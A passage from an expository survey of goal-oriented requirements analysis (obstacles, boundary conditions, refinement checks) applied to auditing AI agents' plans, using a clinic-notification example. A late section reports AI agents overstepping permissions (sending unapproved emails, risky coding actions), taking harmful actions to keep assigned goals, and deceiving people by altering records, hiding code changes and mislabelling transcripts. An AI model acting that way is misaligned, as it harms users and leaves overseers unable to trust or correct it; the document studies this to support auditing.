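Engineers can also give the task to a different agent, add a goal that restores normal service after a failure, or do nothing about a minor obstacle. The remaining strategy is to weaken a goal that is too strict. For example, "a mobilized ambulance reaches the incident" becomes "a mobilized ambulance reaches the incident unless it breaks down on the way". This is reasonable for an ambulance, since no goal can keep engines from failing. But if a goal expresses a value, the people who hold that value may not accept the exception, which is also a drawback of the automatic repairs that ACoRe proposes.

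A remedy can also create a new value conflict. Suppose the auditor worries that the relative will forget the message. The agent could explain why the appointment matters, which would make the relative more likely to remember but would disclose much more about the patient's health. Van Lamsweerde and Letier warn that a new goal may interfere with existing ones, so another round of conflict analysis may be needed.

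### Generating obstacles automatically

Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues automated the search in *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness* (2012). In their running example, a train must stop when the signal shows "stop". The model contains two relevant domain properties: a train stops only if the driver responds, and only if the signal is visible. Their method repeats five steps:

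1. A program builds a model of all the behaviour that the domain properties allow.
2. A model checker looks for a trace that violates the goal. It finds one in which the signal changes to "stop" and the driver ignores it.
3. The model checker looks for a trace in which the signal shows "stop" and the train does stop. A trace in which the signal never shows "stop" would satisfy the goal too, but it would give no clue about what stopping requires.
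4. A learning program searches for a rule that fits the failure and excludes the success. Here the rule is "the signal shows 'stop' and the driver does not respond".
5. An engineer selects the obstacles that seem likely and severe, and may add domain properties. The program then assumes that the selected obstacles never occur and starts again.

The next round produces a second obstacle, a hidden signal. The model checker then finds no more violations, so the two obstacles form a complete set for the known domain properties. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the method converges on such a set if the goal is consistent with those properties.

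Applied to the London Ambulance Service, the method reproduced every obstacle that van Lamsweerde and Letier had derived by hand and found others, such as the software withdrawing an ambulance before it reaches the incident. Someone still has to check the results. When the program had too few successful traces to learn from, it proposed obstacles that were too general, such as an unresponsive driver when the signal does not show "stop". One published formula is named "critical care not given to patient" but describes an injured patient who never critically needs a certain resource, which would not make the ambulance service fail.

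Later work automates resolving obstacles as well as finding them. In *Risk-driven revision of requirements models*, Alrajeh, Lamsweerde and colleagues propose a way to automatically revise goals that leave out adverse conditions.

### How likely an obstacle is

A thorough search can find more obstacles than anyone has time to resolve. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2013), in *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles*, observe that earlier techniques gave engineers little help in judging how likely and how damaging obstacles are. In their approach, a goal has to hold only in a stated share of cases, and domain experts estimate how often each obstacle occurs.

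Suppose the clinic wants plan B to reach at least 85% of patients. Staff estimate that 3% of letters get lost, that 4% go to an old address, and that 10% of patients who receive a letter never open it. If these obstacles are independent, 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.90 ≈ 84% of patients receive and open the letter, just below the target. One advantage of this method over counting traces is that the estimates come from people who know the clinic.

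The figures may still be guesses. If the share of unopened letters could be from 5% to 20%, plan B reaches between 74% and 88% of patients, and the clinic can't tell whether it meets the target. *Handling Knowledge Uncertainty in Risk-Based Requirements Engineering* (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde) therefore treats the estimates themselves as uncertain. With a range like this, the clinic can at least see which figure to investigate first.

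### Failures of a learned component as obstacles

Deriving obstacles requires domain properties, and nobody can list everything that makes a neural network fail. Van Lamsweerde and Letier had a mild version of this problem with an ambulance-tracking system. They had no details of how it worked, so they stopped at "the reported location is wrong", which was enough to plan a remedy. An auditor of a language model can likewise list "the agent misreads the consent record" without explaining how that happens, but this doesn't show when to expect the mistake.

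In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) use testing to look for the circumstances in which a goal fails. Their framework, REAL, treats repeated failures of a machine-learning system as obstacles in a KAOS model. They demonstrate it on a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians, using a neural network to detect them and a conventional program to control the brakes. A search program generates scenes that differ in the pedestrian's size, clothing and crossing direction, and in the weather. The engineers discard failures outside the conditions the car is meant for, group the rest and name each group.

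The network consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, which became the obstacle "pedestrian size too small". Fog and poor visual contrast produced two more groups. The team then tried several remedies:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger network | Accuracy rose by 17%, but the car still braked too late at short distances. |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | In scenes that had always ended in a collision, collisions fell to zero in normal weather. |
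| Further training on 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement. |
| Gentle braking at 30% confidence and full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs). |

Bennaceur and colleagues blame the larger network's late braking on its processing time, which rose by 1.6 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in that time, so something else probably caused the late braking.

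The improvements come from standard remedies, as the paper acknowledges, and the study includes no comparison with a team working without REAL. The framework contributes a record of which obstacle each remedy addresses and which assumption it changes. Its list of obstacles can be complete only for the scenes that the search can generate. For example, a dog running into the road would not appear in these experiments, because nobody included it among the conditions to vary.

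Engineers have to discard failures that fall outside the intended conditions, since no car has to work in impossible weather. But they can also make any requirement hold by narrowing those conditions until the failures no longer count. Bennaceur and colleagues kept fog in the intended conditions because drivers do encounter it. No real stakeholders took part in such decisions, and the paper leaves values such as fairness to future work, although a detector that recognizes adults but misses children arguably already raises a question of fairness.

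### A regret score that decides when to stop

Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, apply obstacle analysis to agents that act without supervision. Their mechanism, MS-RGR, starts from a KAOS model with obstacles and a ranked list of responses, from carrying on to calling a human. While the agent runs, a score between 0 and 1 determines which responses it may use:

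score = min(1, P × S / T).

P starts at 0.1 and grows by about 16% with each prompt the agent sends to the user. S rises when users respond slowly, refuse or give up. T, the user's remaining trust, starts at 1 and shrinks as scores accumulate. When the score reaches 0.6, the agent must interrupt its task or switch to a safe mode. At a higher threshold, set at 0.8 in some experiments, a human takes over. A separate "surprise" signal, for events that the goal model does not cover, makes the agent more cautious even when the score is low.

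In the paper's example, a care-home resident takes 15 seconds to respond to a reminder instead of the expected five, which contributes to an S of 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, T is 0.8 and the score is 0.135 × 1.58 / 0.8 ≈ 0.27, so the agent continues. After five unanswered prompts, T is 0.6 and the score is about 0.56, just below the threshold.

Almohammadi and colleagues define regret as a comparison between the chosen action and a better alternative, but their formula includes no alternative and mostly measures how badly the user is responding to the agent. So in plan A, if the relative answers at the expected speed and does not object, the first call scores about 0.06. The gate lets it through, although the disclosure has already happened.

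The team tested the mechanism in a simulation with 100 random seeds and 100 steps per run. At each step, the user resisted with a probability of 70% and something unexpected happened with a probability of 20%. The main test froze the sensor that detects surprises:

| Version | Runs that ended in silent failure | Average steps before the first intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Full mechanism | 0% | 4.1 |
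| Trust held constant | 34% | 28.7 |
| Surprise signal only | 96% | 72.0 |

The last row is a weak baseline because that version depends on the signal that the test disables. The simulation also has no independent measure of harm. It counts an intervention as a false alarm only if the score was below the threshold, so zero false alarms does not show whether the interventions were necessary. These numbers show that the mechanism works as designed, which is roughly what the paper claims in calling them feasibility evidence.

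In a second experiment, Almohammadi and colleagues used AgentHarm, a benchmark of requests for agents to carry out harmful tasks with tools. They took recorded responses from seven models to 208 scenarios and calculated where the gate would have intervened. Refusal rates rose noticeably for only two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 84.1% to 90.9%, or 14 more scenarios, and GPT-OSS-120B went from 95.5% to 100%. The other five refused less than 7% of the tasks, and the gate changed their refusal rates by at most 0.6 percentage points in either direction. Almohammadi and colleagues conclude that the gate strengthens a model's existing safety training but cannot replace it.

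The experiment does not really support that conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 had simulated tools, and the graders checked whether it used them. The five models that did not improve received the prompts in a plain chat, and a program searched their replies for phrases such as "I cannot". A chat reply contains no series of tool calls for the gate to interrupt, so these runs did not properly test it. The paper is inconsistent about GPT-OSS-120B, but its results table lists it among the models with tools. If the table is right, the models that improved are exactly the ones that had tools.

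For the replay, the team also replaced the user's response time with a fixed weight for each type of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4 for copyright. This gave the gate advance information about the type of harm in each task, which an agent at the clinic would not have. Even so, under the paper's formulas, a copyright task with no other warning signs reaches the threshold only at about the seventh tool call. A gate that waits for evidence to build up suits harms that accumulate gradually, such as pestering a patient with reminders.

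### Obstacles compared with value conflicts

An obstacle defeats a goal with the help of the domain properties alone, whereas a boundary condition can also rely on other goals. High water together with methane is therefore no obstacle to either of the mine's goals. Nothing in the domain prevents the controller from running the pump, and nothing prevents it from switching the pump off. The clinic has examples of both:

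| Circumstance | Obstacle | Boundary condition |
|---|---|---|
| The relative forgets the message. | yes, to "the relative passes the message on" | no |
| The agent tells a relative without the patient's consent. | yes, to the patients' goal | no |
| The patient misses an appointment and never consents. | no | yes, for plan A and the patients' goal |

When a patient withholds consent, nothing in the system has failed, so an auditor who examines each goal separately has no reason to report a problem. Obstacle analysis that starts from the patients' goal shows that telling a relative breaks that goal, but the auditor still has to notice that plan A requires calling the relative. The conflict check finds that link even if every person and device behaves exactly as planned.

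A conflict check assumes that those expectations hold. One repair for plan A is to call the relative only if the patient consents, which removes the conflict. However, the agent cannot observe consent and can only read the patient's record, so the repaired plan depends on the expectation □(Record → Consent), which means "whenever the record shows consent, the patient does consent". If the auditor enters this expectation as a fact, the check detects no conflict.

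The repaired plan assumes that if a patient's record shows consent, the patient consents. Obstacle analysis involves negating this assumption and looking for ways a record could show consent that the patient does not give. The patient may have withdrawn consent by phone without anyone updating the file, or the agent may have opened the file of another patient with the same name. In both cases, the agent follows the repaired plan as it understands it and still tells a relative something the patient wanted to keep private.

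## Whether conflicts appear only among subgoals

Some value conflicts arise only in the plan. A manager who compares the clinic's goal with the patients' goal has no reason to object to either, and the conflict first appears in plan A. Other conflicts already exist between the parent goals, and a faulty plan can hide them. If every conflict were of the first kind, an auditor would learn nothing from approving a task's goals, and only the plan would matter. All of this follows from the definition of a refinement.

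### Conflicts that every correct plan inherits

Suppose the clinic also lets patients refuse all contact. Let Reached mean that the patient learns of the missed appointment from the clinic, and let Refuse mean that the patient currently wants no contact. Two goals then apply:

- The clinic's goal: □(Missed → ◇Reached).
- The refusal goal: □(Refuse → ¬Contact).

The clinic cannot reach a patient without contacting them, so the model also contains the domain property □(Reached → Contact). The two goals diverge under the boundary condition ◇(Missed ∧ □Refuse), which means that at some point a patient misses an appointment and from then on refuses all contact. The clinic then has to reach the patient but may not contact them.

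A better plan cannot remove this conflict. Let G be the parent goal, V the other goal, BC the boundary condition and S₁, …, Sₙ the subgoals of any correct plan for G.

1. The plan is a complete refinement, so {S₁, …, Sₙ, Dom} ⊨ G. Any trace that satisfies the subgoals and the domain properties also satisfies G.
2. BC is a boundary condition for G and V, so no trace satisfies Dom, BC, G and V together.
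3. Therefore no trace satisfies Dom, BC, V and all the subgoals. Such a trace would satisfy G by step 1, and step 2 rules that out.

The argument applies to letters, phone calls and any method that nobody has thought of yet. Asking the AI agent for another plan won't help here, because people can resolve the conflict only by changing one of the goals.

Steps 1 to 3 show that the logical inconsistency also holds in the plan. But the definition that Degiovanni and colleagues restate also requires minimality, which can fail at this lower level in two ways.

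A plan may contain subgoals that don't contribute to the conflict. Suppose the plan is "send a letter" and "the patient opens it". Sending the letter already breaks the refusal goal, so the contradiction remains if the auditor drops "the patient opens it". A tool that tests the whole plan together with the refusal goal would then reject the boundary condition, although the conflict is real. The auditor can avoid this by removing goals one at a time, as long as the contradiction remains, and testing the smaller set.

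The plan may also contradict the boundary condition by itself, without V. For example, the agent might plan to wait until the patient accepts contact again, expecting that every patient eventually will. The plan fails if a patient never does, even if nobody has a refusal goal. Formally, the auditor has found an obstacle to the plan instead of a divergence, but the clinic has the same problem as before.

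### Conflicts that a plan adds

Satisfying a plan's subgoals is sufficient to satisfy the parent goal but usually not necessary, so the parent goal usually allows traces that the plan excludes. In some circumstances, the plan may exclude every trace that the parent goal allows and that is compatible with V. The plan then conflicts with V even though the parent goal does not.

The clinic's two plans are an example. V is now the patients' confidentiality goal again, for one patient and one relative:

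| Part | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G | □(Missed → ◇Reached) | If the patient misses an appointment, the clinic eventually reaches the patient. |
| V | □(Disclose → Consent) | The clinic discloses health information only while the patient consents. |
| Plan A | □(Missed → ◇Tell) | After a missed appointment, the agent eventually calls the relative and mentions it. |
| Plan B | □(Missed → ◇Letter) | After a missed appointment, the agent eventually sends the patient a letter. |
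| Domain property | □(Tell → (Reached ∧ Disclose)) | The call reaches the patient and discloses health information. |
| Domain property | □(Letter → Reached) | The letter reaches the patient. |

V is the contrapositive of the earlier formula □(¬Consent → ¬Disclose). No domain property connects Letter with Disclose, so in the model a letter can reach the patient without disclosing anything. The model is also optimistic, since in it relatives are reliable and no letter gets lost.

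Both plans entail G, because each requires an action that reaches the patient. Regression gave ◇(Missed ∧ □¬Consent) as the boundary condition for plan A and the patients' goal. It is still a boundary condition here, because plan A requires a disclosure to which the patient never consents.

For G and V, one trace is enough to show that it is not a boundary condition:

| State 0 | State 1 | Every later state |
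|---|---|---|
| Missed | Letter, Reached | nothing |

Everything not listed is false. The patient misses an appointment and never consents, so the condition is true. The letter reaches the patient, so G holds, and the agent discloses nothing, so V holds. The same trace satisfies plan B, so the condition isn't a boundary condition for plan B and V either.

### Leaving out the planner's own choices

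The trace rules out one formula, but G and V have other boundary conditions under the standard definition, as almost any two goals do. One of them looks quite reasonable. Suppose the clinic can reach patients only through relatives or by letter, so that □(Reached → (Tell ∨ Letter)) is a domain property. Then the formula

◇(Missed ∧ □(¬Consent ∧ ¬Letter))

meets all three conditions for G and V. It describes a patient who misses an appointment, never consents and never gets a letter.

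But the agent decides whether to send letters, so the formula describes a bad decision by the planner as if it were a circumstance the planner had to face. If formulas like this count, plan A's conflict already exists between the parent goals, and so does every other conflict that a careless plan could cause. The question of where conflicts arise would then have no useful answer.

An auditor should therefore accept only conditions on what the planner does not control. In this model, a boundary condition may mention Missed and Consent, but not Tell, Letter, Reached or Disclose. With this restriction, G and V have no boundary condition. Whatever the sequence of missed appointments and consents, the agent can satisfy both goals by sending a letter after every missed appointment and never calling the relative, so no formula about Missed and Consent alone can describe a clash. The agent doesn't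 need to know the future to do this, so the goals are also realizable. The same reasoning clears plan B.

The restriction also matters for inherited conflicts. It would be odd to call a condition such as "exactly one of the goals holds" an inherited conflict, because a plan can prevent it by satisfying both goals. A plan cannot prevent conditions outside the planner's control, although it can assume they will not occur, like the plan that expects every patient to accept contact.

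Under the restricted definition, G and V diverge in some circumstance only if every way of achieving G in that circumstance violates V. The domain properties determine which ways are available. If the clinic has no postal addresses and can reach patients only through relatives, G and V do diverge, and the conflict comes from the goals rather than plan A. An auditor who overlooks a workable option, such as calling the patient's own phone, will attribute to the goals a conflict that another plan could avoid. If the auditor instead counts an option that doesn't exist, they will wrongly attribute the conflict to the plan and have the agent look for an alternative that nobody can carry out.

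A value goal can also be refined too narrowly. Suppose a privacy officer refines confidentiality into several rules, including one that the clinic puts nothing about appointments on paper. Plan B breaks this rule but still respects confidentiality. If a plan conflicts with a subgoal of a value, the auditor should check the plan against the value goal itself before rejecting it.

### Conflicts that a faulty plan hides

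Conflicts between parent goals appear in the plan only if the plan entails its parent goal. An AI-generated plan comes with no proof that it does, and a conflict can disappear if the plan omits part of its task.

Take the patient who refuses all contact. Plan C is to send a letter immediately after a missed appointment, unless the patient refuses contact:

□((Missed ∧ ¬Refuse) → Letter).

A conflict check finds no conflict between plan C and the refusal goal. However, the clinic asked the agent to reach every patient who misses an appointment, and plan C doesn't do that. The parent goals still conflict. The agent has settled this conflict in favour of the patients who refuse and hasn't told anyone about it.

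Most people would probably approve of plan C. But an agent told to keep its calls under five minutes could also leave out the patients who need an interpreter without saying so, and its plan would pass the same check. An empty plan would pass too, because it contains nothing that could conflict.

A refinement check exposes the omission. The auditor uses a program to search for a trace that satisfies the plan and the domain properties but violates G. For plan C, the program can return a trace in which a patient misses an appointment, refuses contact from then on and never hears from the clinic. This trace shows which people the plan leaves out, so the clinic can decide whether it meant to include them.

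The same check catches a plan that drops a value. If the clinic's instructions include confidentiality, the parent goal is G ∧ V. Plan A's three leaf goals, from finding the number to passing the message on, are compatible with one another. An auditor who looked for conflicts only among the plan's subgoals would approve plan A, because confidentiality isn't one of them. A check of whether the plan entails G ∧ V fails and produces a trace in which the relative hears about the appointment without the patient's consent.

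"Conflicts among subgoals" is slightly misleading even for the clinic's case, where a subgoal conflicts with a goal that the planner left out. The auditor has to supply the value goals, V, and compare the plan with them. Comparing the plan only with V would allow an agent that does nothing, and checking only that it entails G would allow plan A.

### How obstacles pass up and down

Any obstacle that makes the parent goal G fail also makes at least one subgoal in the plan fail, because the subgoals together would guarantee G. For example, the clinic's goal fails if the patient has moved abroad and told nobody. Under plan A the relative cannot pass the message on, and under plan B the letter does not arrive.

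In the other direction, an obstacle to a subgoal may be harmless to the parent. Van Lamsweerde and Letier formalize the goal that, within three minutes of an emergency call, the service mobilizes an available ambulance that can reach the incident within 11 minutes. Its subgoals are that someone files the incident, that the service allocates an ambulance and that the allocated ambulance sets out. If the crew takes a different vehicle, the last subgoal fails, but the parent goal still holds if that vehicle is also available and close enough.

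An obstacle to a subgoal also obstructs the parent goal if the parent cannot hold without the subgoal. In the runway example, aquaplaning keeps the wheels from turning. The software is required only to make reverse thrust available when the wheels turn, so it could also provide thrust when they don't. Aquaplaning therefore defeats the parent goal only if the software withholds thrust when the wheels aren't turning.

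Obstacles can also be refined, and the rule for them is simpler. Van Lamsweerde and Letier note that if an obstacle defeats a goal, each of its alternative causes defeats the goal too. If "the letter never arrives" is an obstacle, so is any condition sufficient to keep the letter from arriving.

These rules support the advice to look for obstacles at the leaf goals. Suppose an engineer has a complete set of obstacles for every leaf goal. If none of them occurs, every leaf goal holds, so the parent holds too. The engineer has therefore covered every way the parent can fail, though the list includes some obstacles that would not have mattered. But this works only if the refinement is complete. If the plan omits "the relative passes the message on", nobody will look for obstacles to it.

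### Predicting conflicts from an abstract plan

Researchers in AI planning have dealt with a similar question since the 1970s. A hierarchical planner first outlines a plan and then fills in the details. If it could detect from the outline that the details will conflict, it could avoid filling them in.

One way to outline a plan is to ignore some of the conditions that actions require. The planner in *Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning*, by Yang, Tenenberg and Woods, does this, and the paper shows that any detailed solution has a structurally similar solution at the most abstract level. So if the abstract problem has no solution, neither does the detailed one. Similarly, an inherited conflict rules out everything below it.

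The converse often fails. In *The Downward Refinement Property*, Bacchus and Yang (1991) study hierarchies in which the planner can fill in the details of every abstract solution without going back to change it, provided the detailed problem has a solution. They give conditions that guarantee this property and can be checked quickly by a program. In a longer report, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, they call the property a strong requirement that hierarchies do not often meet in practice.

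The longer report models the failures with a probability p that a planner can refine a given solution to the next level. If p is 0.9 and there are four refinement steps, a planner that never revises its earlier choices has only a 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% chance of finishing. In experiments with two planners, working from abstract solutions made the search more efficient only if most of them could be refined, and otherwise sometimes made it less efficient.

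Even a hierarchy with the downward refinement property would not justify approving an outline and leaving the rest to the agent. The property guarantees that a good refinement exists, but the agent may choose a different one. For example, plan B is a good refinement of "Contact the patient", but plan A also refines it.

Clement, Durfee and Barrett (2007), in *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination*, separate these two possibilities. They attach "summary information" to each abstract step, which lists the conditions the step could need or bring about under any of its refinements. A condition is marked "must" if it applies in every refinement and "may" if it applies only in some. The summary also records roughly when the condition applies, for example at the start of the step or throughout it. A program works these lists out from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards, and then tests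 two properties of a set of abstract plans:

- CanAnyWay: the plans succeed however the agents fill in the details.
- MightSomeWay: the plans succeed for at least one way of filling them in.

In one of their examples, a rover on Mars can take several routes between two points. The direct route needs 4 watts, and the others need up to 6. With 3 watts available, the planner can reject the trip without looking at any route. With 4 watts, the trip is possible but the choice of route matters. With 6 watts, every route works, so the planner can leave the choice until later.

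The clinic's abstract step "contact the patient" has this summary:

| Effect | Plan A | Plan B | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | yes | yes | must |
| Disclose | yes | no | may |

For a patient who never consents, some ways of carrying out "contact the patient" are compatible with V, but not all. If the auditor blocks the call, every remaining option is acceptable. Blocking an option is one of the moves in Clement and colleagues' planning algorithm. If the summary had marked Disclose as "must", no refinement could have respected confidentiality, and the auditor would have had to return to the parent goals. A conflict that arises only in the subgoals can therefore be detected one level higher if someone has summarized what the subgoals might do.

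The summaries lose some information. In a factory example, a production manager needs a certain machine whichever option they choose, but the summary marks the need as "may" because the program uses only the summaries one level down. An auditor could make the same mistake with Disclose and search for a harmless option that doesn't exist. The quick test for MightSomeWay also skips an exhaustive search through possible schedules, so only its negative answers are reliable. Clement and colleagues report that their test for CanAnyWay, which an auditor needs before leaving the details to an agent, is both sound and complete.

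These methods were built mainly for conflicts over timing and shared equipment. In the factory, three managers compete for machines and vehicles, and the planner can remove all the conflicts by scheduling maintenance first, production second and the transfer of other parts last. *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003) applies summary information to a single agent's simultaneous goals and uses it to reschedule during execution. The clinic's agent could use this method to postpone the call if a patient consents later. If the patient never consents, no schedule helps, because confidentiality always applies.

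A more serious problem for AI agents is that someone has to list every refinement in advance. *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (2017) describes how to extract abstract actions automatically, but it too starts from a supplied library of plans. A language model can come up with a way of contacting a patient that is in no library, such as writing to a colleague it found online. The summary might then omit Disclose, which would make a positive result for CanAnyWay worthless. The guarantee is much stronger for an agent that can only choose from a fixed set of actions.

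### Harmful steps toward acceptable tasks

Logic can show that an acceptable task may have an unacceptable plan, but not that AI agents choose such plans. The evidence from 2026 that they do consists of some incidents and one controlled study of a slightly different situation.

In February 2026, Anthropic released a report on the risk of sabotage by its new model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the model sent emails without permission when pushed to optimise its goals. It also took risky actions in coding tasks without permission and sometimes manipulated or deceived participants.

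In the emails and the coding actions, as in plan A, the model took a step that nobody had approved. They are good evidence that this happens, but they don't show how often, because people rarely write up harmless runs. The emails also show how hard it is to have the right value goal ready, since nobody can list in advance every email that an agent should not send. A more general goal, such as "send no email without a person's permission", would have covered these cases, and an auditor could reuse it for many tasks.

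In the controlled study *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) paired assigned goals with harmful actions so that the model could keep its goal only by doing the harm. The conflict is therefore between the parent goals, and no plan can satisfy both. In the clinic example, a harmless route is available, and the study can't show whether a model would pick the harmful one in that situation.

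It does show what one model did with conflicts that it could not plan around. The researchers placed 94 conflicts in a simulated mailbox and varied how much the model had to work out for itself:

| What the model had to do | Runs that ended in the harmful action |
|---|---|
| Act on a prompt that stated the harm was the only way to keep the goal | 45% |
| Infer this from messages that were already open | 25% |
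| Find the messages first, then infer it | 3% |

The model did the harm in only 3% of those runs, but in 84% it neither did the harm nor refused. Jaipersaud and Creager rightly point out that an overall rate of harmful actions doesn't separate these runs from refusals. As with plan C, the lack of a visible clash doesn't mean that the model handled the conflict well, since in many of these runs it may never have got far enough to face it.

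In the same study, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose the harmful action 48% of the time when it described its next action in a sentence, but 74% of the time when it had to issue the action as a tool call in the same scenarios. An agent's description of what it will do may therefore look safer than what it does, which matters for anyone who audits written plans. This was a single older model, and current models could behave quite differently.

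A test closer to the clinic's case would offer the model both a harmful and a harmless way to complete the task and count how often it takes each. The existing categories would not be enough, because they group a run that takes the harmless way with one that makes no progress.

Some harmful steps do not serve the task. Anthropic published case studies in summer 2026 in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. In what the company calls agentic misalignment, an AI model acts on a motivation of its own against the user's instructions, such as protecting another model. A goal model of the assigned task does not contain that motivation at any level, so comparing parent goals with their subgoals won't reveal it.

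The minimality condition for refinements provides a partial check. If the auditor can delete "edit the log" from a plan and the remaining subgoals still entail the task's goal, the step must be there for some other reason. That reason will often be innocent, because agents add many unnecessary steps, but the auditor knows which step to ask about. An agent that leaves the step out of its written plan would also escape this check.

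## Building goal models with language models

Every check described so far starts from a goal model, and writing one by hand takes far longer than an AI agent takes to write a plan. To keep up, an auditor would need a program to write most of the model. Language models can already draft goal models from interviews and project documents, but the drafts contain errors that matter for an audit.

### From an interview to a goal graph

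In 2023, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to write goal models for two case studies, and in 2024 Siddeshwar and colleagues generated them from user stories. Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025), in *Generative Goal Modeling*, started a step earlier, with interviews. They used 34 transcripts from a graduate course in requirements engineering. For each, one student interviewed another about a web application the other knew well, such as an email or travel site. The interviewer then listed the goals they had heard.

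The method uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and has four steps:

1. Extract goals. GPT-4o reads four turns of the conversation at a time, moves on by two turns, and lists every goal that the speakers express. The prompt includes van Lamsweerde's definition of a goal. A second prompt asks for the phrases that support each goal. The program repeats the extraction ten times, because a goal missing from one run may turn up in another.
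2. Merge duplicates. A program converts each goal into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It groups goals with similar embeddings and keeps one goal from each group at random.
3. Add implied goals. GPT-4o describes the application and each remaining goal, then adds two or three broader goals that nobody mentioned but that group the others together.
4. Infer refinement links. GPT-4o completes a short Python program that states which goals refine which. If the code does not run or the links form a loop, the program asks again.

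In an interview about email, for example, GPT-4o placed the goal "Summarize emails using an AI assistant" under "Understand key points and summarize received emails", which it placed under an implied goal, "Organize and classify incoming emails".

When GPT-4o received a whole transcript at once instead of through the short reading window, it found more goals in each of the first three tenths than in later parts, and the fewest in the last tenth. It could therefore easily miss a patient's remark at the end of an interview that her brother must not hear about her treatment. About 16% of the phrases it quoted as support did not appear in the transcript, compared with 6% for the short window.

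Merging duplicate goals can hide a value conflict from an audit. About 80% of the groups contained paraphrases of a single goal, but the rest mixed different goals on the same topic. One group contained both "Push code to version control" and "Edit text-based files", so keeping one at random loses the other. "Tell the family about missed appointments" and "Tell nobody in the family about missed appointments" are also on the same topic and use nearly the same words. If they are grouped together, the program deletes one side of the conflict before any check can find it. This was unlikely in the study because Sharfuddin and Breaux built a separate model for each interview, so goals from different interviewees were never grouped together. An auditor who combines interviews with the clinic's staff and its patients should merge goals only within each person's list.

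Implied goals need a different precaution, because no phrase in the transcript supports them. A language model given plan A's phone call might add a plausible goal above it, such as "Involve families in patients' care", that nobody at the clinic asked for. The call would then appear to serve a purpose that it doesn't have. The generated code keeps implied goals in a separate list, so an auditor can ask someone at the clinic to confirm each one.

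### How many goals and links are right

Sharfuddin and Breaux checked the extracted goals by hand and report that 98.7% had support in the transcripts. They found two that did not. In one case, GPT-4o turned an obstacle into a goal by listing "Save and read posts when offline" when the speaker had described being unable to do this.

Completeness was a bigger problem. GPT-4o found 173 of the 249 goals that the students had listed, or about 69%, and missed the other 76. It also found 30 goals that the students had overlooked. The paper reports that GPT-4o matched 62.0% of the human goals, but that percentage is out of all 279 goals, including the 30 that the students had not listed. The students' lists are an imperfect standard, since some students added goals that the interviewee had never expressed.

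To test the links, the researchers sampled pairs of goals, some that GPT-4o had linked and some that it had not, and judged for themselves whether one goal refined the other:

| | A link belongs there | No link belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o drew a link | 227 | 73 |
| GPT-4o drew no link | 80 | 170 |

GPT-4o was right about 397 of the 550 pairs (72.2%). Of the links it drew, 76% were right, and 32% of the pairs it left unlinked should have had a link. Thirty goals form 435 pairs, and a typical goal model links only a small share of them, so missing links probably far outnumber wrong ones. Missing links are also harder to notice, because a reviewer sees only the links in the model.

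People find this task difficult too. On their first 50 pairs, the two researchers' agreement was 0.288, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then wrote four rules for deciding, and their agreement on the next 50 pairs rose to 0.711.

One of these rules accepts any step in a process as a refinement of the process. By that standard, "phone the relative" refines "reach the patient", although in KAOS it would be only part of a refinement. Sharfuddin and Breaux exclude refinements that need several subgoals together and leave conflicts and obstacles to future work. The 72.2% therefore measures whether a model can tell which goals belong under which, not whether the subgoals would achieve the parent. An auditor who wants to check whether they would has to group the subgoals first.

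A newer model did somewhat better. Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026), in *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, used the same method with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on 43 interviews. The first author checked 15 of the resulting goal models and judged 82% of the refinements accurate. The check seems to have covered only links that GPT-5.4 mini produced, so the comparable earlier figure is 76%, not 72.2%. The 82% figure also rests on one person's judgment.

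An accuracy of 82% per link is not high enough when an argument depends on several links. If the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right falls quickly:

| Links that must all be right | At 82% per link | At 99% per link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 99% |
| 3 | 55% | 97% |
| 5 | 37% | 95% |
| 10 | 14% | 90% |

Errors are probably not independent, because a language model that misinterprets one goal may get all of that goal's links wrong. The errors would then be concentrated in fewer goal models, and more than 14% of goal models with ten links would have no errors. The average number of errors would stay the same. The study's goal models averaged 69 links in one group of interviews and 51 in the other, so they would contain an average of about 12 and 9 wrong links, respectively. A generated goal model is a useful draft for someone who knows the clinic and can check each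 link, but an auditor should not run a formal check on it before that review.

The interviews also limit what a goal model can contain. Singhal and colleagues compared untrained interviewers who had AI assistance with trained interviewers who had none. The assisted interviewers asked about twice as many follow-up questions but covered fewer topics, an average of 9.6 compared with 14.5. The design cannot separate the effect of the assistance from that of the training, but the way the software chose topics may have contributed. A language model derived them from companies' business goals, and the researchers kept the ones that the interviewer knew best. At the clinic, a script written this way would probably cover missed appointments and unfilled slots, but might never ask how patients feel about calls to relatives. The model would then omit the patients' goal, however accurate its links were.

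### Translating goals into LTL

A person can review a goal written in English, but a solver needs a formula. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested translation from English to formulas on 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. Without help, GPT-4o translated 49 of them correctly (43.8%). It identified 98.5% of the basic facts that the formulas needed, such as "the GPS signal is back". Most of its errors came from combining these facts. In one requirement, the system had to average two readings "unless" the GPS signal returned. GPT-4o made the absence of a signal part of the condition that triggers the rule, when the rule should have applied until the signal came back.

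Such errors are easy to overlook because 89.3% of the formulas were well formed. A model checker would have accepted those formulas, although about half of them had the wrong meaning.

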